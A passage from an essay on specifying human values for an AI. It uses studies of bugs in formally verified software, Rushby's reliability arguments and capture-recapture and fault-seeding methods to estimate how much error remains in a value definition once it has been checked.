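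The veto is most useful when the judge can learn enough to follow the reasoning. Yudkowsky distinguishes conclusions that people would readily accept once someone explained them, those that would take years of education to accept, and those that people would find incomprehensible. A judge can hear the explanation for the first kind and could, in principle, spend the years needed for the second. If the judge vetoes an incomprehensible conclusion, we learn little more than that the judge didn't understand it. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolated wishes behind such conclusions to have much more power to prevent things than to bring them about.

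He also hoped that people would eventually know enough to replace extrapolation with direct voting. Disputed changes could wait until then, when real people with better information would vote on them. But the AI would have helped shape those voters' education and the world they grew up in, so their approval would be less independent of the definition than a veto today.

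## Estimating how much error remains

The Last Judge has to estimate how likely the outcome is to be good, which depends partly on whether the value definition still contains an error after people have reviewed and tested it. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because they have records of many houses and everyone agrees on which ones burned. The closest equivalent for formal definitions is a few studies of verified software.

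### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems in which several computers cooperate to keep a service running if one of them fails. All three came with machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, fed the systems damaged and duplicated messages, and found 16 bugs.

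| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | A check looked at the wrong variable |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unverified code linking the program to the network and disk | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before saving the new one |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

One of the specification errors was in a system called IronFleet. A customer's computer that gets no reply will resend its request, so the server has to recognize duplicates. Otherwise, a $100 deposit could be credited twice. IronFleet's program did recognize duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this check by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification.

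The developers agreed that the specification didn't cover duplicates, but denied that this was a bug. In their view, duplicates were outside the property they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

The other specification error was in a test program for a system called Chapar. The program was supposed to check that anyone who sees the message "Uploaded" can also see the new photo. It checked the message a second time instead of the photo, so the check always succeeded.

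Neither error made the existing programs misbehave. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component can fail only if the program contains a mistake and the specification or the tools contain a matching mistake that hides it. They think this helps explain why they found no protocol bugs in more than eight months of looking. By comparison, a year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, says only that the verified parts have no bugs "as far as we know".

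A proof changes where the remaining errors are likely to be. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* places them in the gap between the specification and the world, and in side channels (routes the specification doesn't mention, such as the time a calculation takes). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects that as AI automates the writing of proofs, the hard part will be making sure the specification states the right properties.

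Similar mistakes in a value definition would be more likely to cause harm. IronFleet's programmers did more than their specification required, so the specification's omission did no harm. An AI that maximizes a value definition has no reason to supply what the definition leaves out.

### Why these counts are not a base rate

Two specification errors in three systems should not be taken as a probability of error for value definitions. Fonseca and colleagues warn that their numbers are small and that they may have missed bugs. The systems were also research prototypes, written by specialists who wanted to show what verification could do.

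Other studies give very different figures. About half of the specifications in CLEVER were arguably wrong, while Goldweber and colleagues found ten errors in six much larger systems. The figures depend on who wrote the specifications, how long they were, and how hard people looked for errors. A definition of human values doesn't clearly belong with any of these groups of specifications.

These studies also mostly count errors the developers could confirm. The IronFleet dispute was unusual, but similar disputes could be common for a value definition. Researchers who counted only the faults everyone accepted would miss any error in the result about parents, but if they counted every result somebody rejected, they would count improvements as errors.

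Without a base rate, people have to ask whether a value definition has features that make errors more or less likely than in software.

### Reasons to expect more errors

In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who works on verification, calls human brains a legacy system "worth engineering around if we can". A legacy system is old software that people still depend on, though it may be hard to understand. Evolution did not select for values that a programmer could easily write down.

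A specification of something complicated needs many clauses, and the clauses can interfere with one another. With *N* clauses, the number of pairs is

*N*(*N* − 1) / 2,

which grows roughly as *N*². The table of possible errors in Ku's and Christiano's definitions listed eight clauses for hers and five for his, which gives 28 pairs and 10 pairs.

Two clauses that are each reasonable can cause problems in combination. For example, Yudkowsky's requirement of broad agreement made his initial rules hard to replace.

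Suppose each clause has a 95 percent chance of being right, each pair has a 99 percent chance of working together, and all these chances are independent. The probability that Ku's definition contains no error is then

0.95⁸ × 0.99²⁸ ≈ 0.50,

and the probability for Christiano's is

0.95⁵ × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.70.

These figures are invented, but they show how a definition can be as likely to be wrong as right even when its author has good reason to trust each part.

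But not every pair of clauses has to interact. Programmers divide large programs into modules that affect each other only in limited ways. Ku's program is partly modular, because each step passes its result to the next. If only neighboring clauses could interfere, there would be 7 pairs instead of 28, and the probability of no error would rise to about 0.62.

But a mistake in an early step can affect all the later ones. If Ku's program gets a woman's standards for changing her mind wrong, it will also misidentify which of her changes of mind are distortions. Those errors can alter her final ranking, which affects the compromise with everyone else.

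### Proving something about a larger system

Chlipala thinks engineers are often too pessimistic about writing specifications. His reason is that most specifications describe parts of a larger system. The definition of a programming language, for example, is hard to get right because it has to state exactly what every feature means. But suppose engineers write an application in that language and prove that the whole system meets the application's simpler specification. A mistake in the language definition that matters to the application would block the proof, so people need to validate only the simpler specification.

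Fonseca and colleagues used a similar method on IronFleet. They combined its specification with that of a small counter program, and proved that the count could reach any number after a single operation. It takes some expertise to notice that a specification doesn't cover duplicate requests, but anyone can see that a counter shouldn't jump from 0 to 1,000.

The same approach could simplify a value definition somewhat. Suppose the top-level requirement is that an AI correctly predicts what people will say after a year of arguing with their opponents. Its theory of belief and desire would then be an internal part, and as long as the predictions were accurate, nobody would have to settle whether Ku's theory was the right one.

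A simple top-level requirement for the idealization is much harder to find. "Do what people would want after ideal reflection" is short in English, but proving that an AI satisfies it requires formalizing it first, and the formal version would be another value definition. A requirement that nobody should die against their will would be easier to formalize, but it wouldn't settle whether parents may favor their children.

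### Reasons to expect fewer errors

An indirect definition may avoid much of this complexity, because it doesn't have to describe what people value. A woman writing her will could list every book she owns and who should get it, or she could ask her daughters to divide the books among themselves. The second version is shorter and has fewer places for a mistake.

The same can be true of a value definition. Take a list with one entry for each of Yudkowsky's 245 drives, and suppose that each entry independently has a 99 percent chance of being right. The chance that the whole list is right is

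0.99²⁴⁵ ≈ 0.09.

An indirect definition with five clauses does better even if each clause has only a 90 percent chance of being right, since

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Chlipala points out that a software specification can be much shorter than the program and easier to check, because it states what the program should do and leaves out the clever methods that make the program fast.

Writing a definition formally also exposes vagueness. If Ku had written only that the AI should follow people's overall preferences, her reader might never have noticed that the definition didn't cover gambles.

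Christiano's definition can be summarized in a paragraph, but the full formula would have to include a large set of brain measurements and a simulated environment. The measurements are less worrying than their length suggests, because someone can compare a model of a brain with the person it came from. The choices about whom to simulate, in what surroundings and for how long are harder to check.

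To test whether a specification is complete enough, Chlipala proposes that a company imagine its biggest competitor writing any program that meets it, and ask whether the result would be acceptable. A hostile programmer given only the one-paragraph summary of Christiano's definition could choose a cruel person, put them in miserable isolation, and stop the simulation at the worst moment, so the summary would need more clauses to rule out these choices.

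A mistake in an indirect definition can also do more damage. If the woman leaves a book off her list, that book may go to the wrong daughter, but if she names the wrong people to divide the books, all of them may go to the wrong daughter. Similarly, choosing the wrong person for Christiano's simulation could affect everything the AI does. So an indirect definition could be less likely to contain an error and still have a worse expected result.

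Formality alone is not much protection either. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, reports that when researchers used automated tools to analyze specifications written in the formal language Z, they found flaws in most of them, though some were for industrial projects. He concludes that a formal specification nobody has analyzed this way is no more likely to be correct than a program nobody has run. He suspects it is less likely to be, because most people have better intuitions about programs. Much of Ku's code is still untested.

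An indirect definition probably has fewer places for an error than a list of values would. It is much less clear whether it has fewer than ordinary software. People can't determine this from the size of the formula, but they might be able to from the results of checking it, if they knew how good the checks were.

### What a clean check is worth

The detection rate of a check is the probability that it finds an error that is present. Let *p* be the probability that a definition is wrong before anyone checks it, and let *d* be the detection rate of each check. If *n* independent checks find nothing, the probability that the definition is still wrong is

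*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)].

The numerator is the probability that there is an error and every check misses it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that there is no error.

The following figures are illustrative. They start from a 50 percent chance of error and assume five clean checks.

| Detection rate of each check | Chance that an error remains |
|---|---|
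| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 25% | 19% |
| 50% | 3% |

The five reports look the same in every row, but they are strong evidence that the definition is right if each check catches half of all errors and no evidence if the checks catch nothing.

Fonseca and colleagues found a real check whose detection rate could fall to zero. IronFleet's build tool ran the verifier on each file and read its output. If the prover crashed, the tool stopped reading before the crash message and treated the file as verified. While the prover was crashing, the tool would accept any program, even one that asserted something false, however many times the check was run.

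Checks can also share a weakness. According to Rushby, engineers once hoped to build extremely reliable software by having separate teams write the same program and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. If each of three versions fails one time in a thousand and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a billion. But experiments and theory showed that failures the versions share can't be ignored, and engineers have largely abandoned the simple form of this idea.

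Checks of a value definition probably share a weakness too, because some errors look like improvements to everyone who does the checking. Suppose a definition has a 50 percent chance of containing one error. Four times out of five, it would be an ordinary mistake that each check has a 50 percent chance of catching. Otherwise it would be an error that no living person could recognize. After five clean checks, the chance that an error remains is

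0.5 × (0.8 × 0.5⁵ + 0.2) / [0.5 × (0.8 × 0.5⁵ + 0.2) + 0.5] ≈ 0.18.

Nearly nine-tenths of that remaining risk comes from the errors nobody could recognize. More checks of the same kind would never bring the total below about 17 percent.

The one-in-five share is made up, and nobody knows the real one. This is the main reason to think the remaining error in a value definition is impossible to measure. Measuring a detection rate directly requires knowing which errors were there to be found.

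### Estimating from two reviewers

People can sometimes estimate a detection rate without a complete list of errors. Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a later catch have marks, they infer that they marked about half the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for two people who review a definition separately. Suppose the first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that she finds about half of all faults. Since she found 15, there should be about 30:

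20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they found 25 different faults, so about 5 remain.

This estimate requires the reviewers to work independently. If they talk to each other, or went to the same lectures, they will tend to find the same faults. There could be another 30 faults that neither would notice because both take the same theory of desire for granted. Those faults would not change their lists, so the estimate would still be 30 when the real total was 60. If instead one reviewer mostly reads the code and the other mostly reads the philosophy, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be too high.

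The reviewers also have to agree on what a fault is. In the example, suppose the second reviewer decides that 5 of the 10 shared faults are really moral improvements. She removes them from her list, which leaves her with 10 faults, and only 5 of those are also on the first reviewer's list. The estimate becomes

20 × 10 / 5 = 40.

The two lists still contain 25 different faults between them, but the estimated number of undiscovered faults rises from 5 to 15. The estimate changed because one reviewer changed her mind about ethics, although neither reviewer has discovered or overlooked anything new in the definition.

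This problem is usually minor for coding slips. The CLEVER team accepted every error that the audit reported. Someone could reasonably use the method to estimate how many slips remain in Ku's code. For disputed moral results, however, the estimate would partly measure how much the reviewers' ethical views differ.

### Planting known faults

Another way to estimate a detection rate is to put faults in deliberately and see how many the reviewers find. Suppose an organizer plants 20 faults and the reviewers find 15 of them, along with 6 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers catch about three-quarters of all faults, so there were about

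6 × 20 / 15 = 8

real faults, and 2 are still there.

Fonseca and colleagues did something similar to test specifications. Their tool planted bugs in a program by disabling parts of it at random, then checked whether the program still passed verification. If it did, the specification might be incomplete. When they tried the tool on three parts of IronFleet, it took an average of 377 attempts in one part, 18 in another and 8,015 in the third to rediscover the missing rule about duplicates. So even a test built to expose this omission could easily have missed it after a few hundred attempts in the wrong part.

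They also recommend planting faults to test the checking tools themselves. IronFleet's build tool accepted everything when the prover crashed. The developers could have discovered this by regularly giving the tool a case it should reject, under the conditions that caused the crash.

To plant faults in a value definition, an organizer could reverse a comparison, delete the clause that discounts distortions, or add Bostrom's lottery to the step that combines people's values. Reviewers shouldn't know which faults are planted, and the organizer has to remove them afterward. Reporting a separate detection rate for each kind of fault would be best, because reviewers might find nine out of ten reversed comparisons but only two out of ten flaws like the lottery, and a single average would hide the difference.

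However, an organizer can only plant faults that she recognizes as faults, so this method can't measure how often reviewers miss errors that only someone wiser than anyone today would notice.

The organizer could still test whether reviewers notice disputed assumptions. For example, she could add a clause that ignores any value that exists only in a relationship or a tradition. People would disagree about whether this is an error, so she would ask the reviewers to list every assumption the definition makes about values and count how many mention this one. If hardly any do, the reviewers probably share a blind spot, and she should look for others with a different background.

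### Rushby on reliability and perfection

The safety rules for aircraft show how hard it is to measure a small risk even when everyone agrees on what a failure is. Rushby takes a type of airplane with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. Suppose it has ten subsystems, each of which could fail catastrophically in ten ways. If none of these 100 failures is to be expected in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of about

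1 / (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹

per hour.

Rushby says that random testing can measure software failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴. Measuring a rate of 10⁻⁹ could take 114,000 years of testing. Even for a rate of 10⁻⁴, the tests have to present each kind of situation as often as it would occur in real use.

Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, doubt that ordinary statistics can reliably estimate how much error remains in software. A program of 1,000 lines with a two-way choice every ten lines has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible paths, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. They also argue that nobody can guarantee that errors in all software follow the patterns that standard statistical methods assume.

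Their conclusion is about software in general, and it allows for success in particular cases. Testing a sample can be enough, just as a pollster doesn't need to question every voter. Rushby mentions a nuclear reactor protection system that engineers assessed for reliability by random testing. But people can't sample the uses of a value definition this way if an AI will apply it only once, to the whole future. They would also often disagree about whether a test had failed.

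Rushby's alternative is an idea from Bev Littlewood, who proposed estimating the probability that software is perfect. Perfect software will never fail, however long people use it. This is different from being correct, because correct software only has to meet its requirements, while perfect software must also have the right requirements. Perfect software can't fail, so

P(failure) = P(failure | imperfect) × P(imperfect) ≤ P(imperfect).

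An assessor who is 99.99 percent sure that a piece of software is perfect can put the chance that it fails on any one use at no more than 1 in 10,000.

One way to understand this probability is as the share of perfect programs among all those that similar teams might have written for the same job. Since nobody can collect those programs, the assessor has to judge how likely each kind of mistake is. From personal experience, Rushby considers errors in formalization the biggest danger, followed by gaps in what the verification covers, with flaws in the proof tools a distant third. He thinks an assessor can reasonably put the chance that a formal specification is wrong at about 1 in 10,000 if engineers have carefully checked that it implies what it should and doesn't imply what it shouldn't.

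That figure wouldn't be reasonable for a value definition. Rushby has in mind small, simple programs that monitor more complicated ones. He also leaves out the risk that people have misunderstood the basic requirements, because he treats this as a problem for the safety case of the whole system. Yet he believes such misunderstandings are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, and they are the most important risk for a value definition.

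Rushby's calculations are most useful when a simple monitor guards a complicated system. If the main system fails once in 10,000 times, and the monitor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail is about 10⁻⁸. An AI could have a monitor that stops it whenever someone is about to die against their will, and engineers might get very good at building one. But to be perfect in Rushby's sense, a monitor would have to catch every bad outcome, which would require a correct definition of what is bad. If the same people wrote the AI's definition and the monitor's, they might make the same mistake in both. Rushby says an assessor has to allow for common causes like this.

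### Having a belief without a measured rate

Rushby distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Even if someone knows that a coin is fair, she can't predict the next toss. If she doesn't know whether it is fair, she can find out by tossing it many times. A finished value definition either contains an error or doesn't, so the uncertainty is of the second kind, except that there are no repeated trials to observe.

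There is no measured error rate for definitions of human values, but people can still have a reasonable degree of belief, or credence, that a particular definition is wrong. Similarly, a jury has no statistics on how often people in exactly the defendant's position are guilty, but its members can still be more or less confident of guilt, and some levels of confidence would be foolish given the evidence.

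It would be unreasonable to put the chance of error in a value definition at 1 in 10,000, because experts have made mistakes in much simpler specifications and nobody has a way to check the disputed results. If even a tiny difference from the right answer counts as an error, it could be reasonable to be almost certain that a definition contains one. But many errors would make no difference to what an AI does. Others have found flaws in Rushby's own specifications, and he reports that none invalidated the theorems he had claimed. The useful estimate is the chance of an error that would change the outcome in a way people have reason to care about.

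People can include their doubts about the checks in that credence. Suppose a judge starts with a 50 percent credence that a definition contains a serious error. She also thinks it equally likely that the available checks catch half of such errors or none of them. If there is an error, the probability that five checks all miss it is

0.5 × 0.5⁵ + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.52.

After five clean checks, her credence that an error remains should be

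0.5 × 0.52 / (0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5) ≈ 0.34.

She would also expect clean reports from worthless checks, so her credence that the checks are worthless should rise from 50 percent to about 66 percent. Her estimate is therefore higher than the average of 3 percent and 50 percent.

More clean reports would hardly help her, because her credence that an error remains can't fall below one-third however many she collects. She could learn much more by finding out how good the checks are. If she became convinced that they catch half of all serious errors, the same five reports would lower her credence to 3 percent.

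In the earlier example, the Last Judge had to be about 91 percent sure of a good outcome before approving it. If only a serious error could make the outcome bad, she should refuse if she thinks the chance of one is 34 percent and approve if she thinks it is 3 percent. Planted faults could help bring her estimate closer to 3 percent for coding slips and known kinds of bad voting rule. For errors that look like improvements to everyone alive, she would have to judge for herself how common they are.
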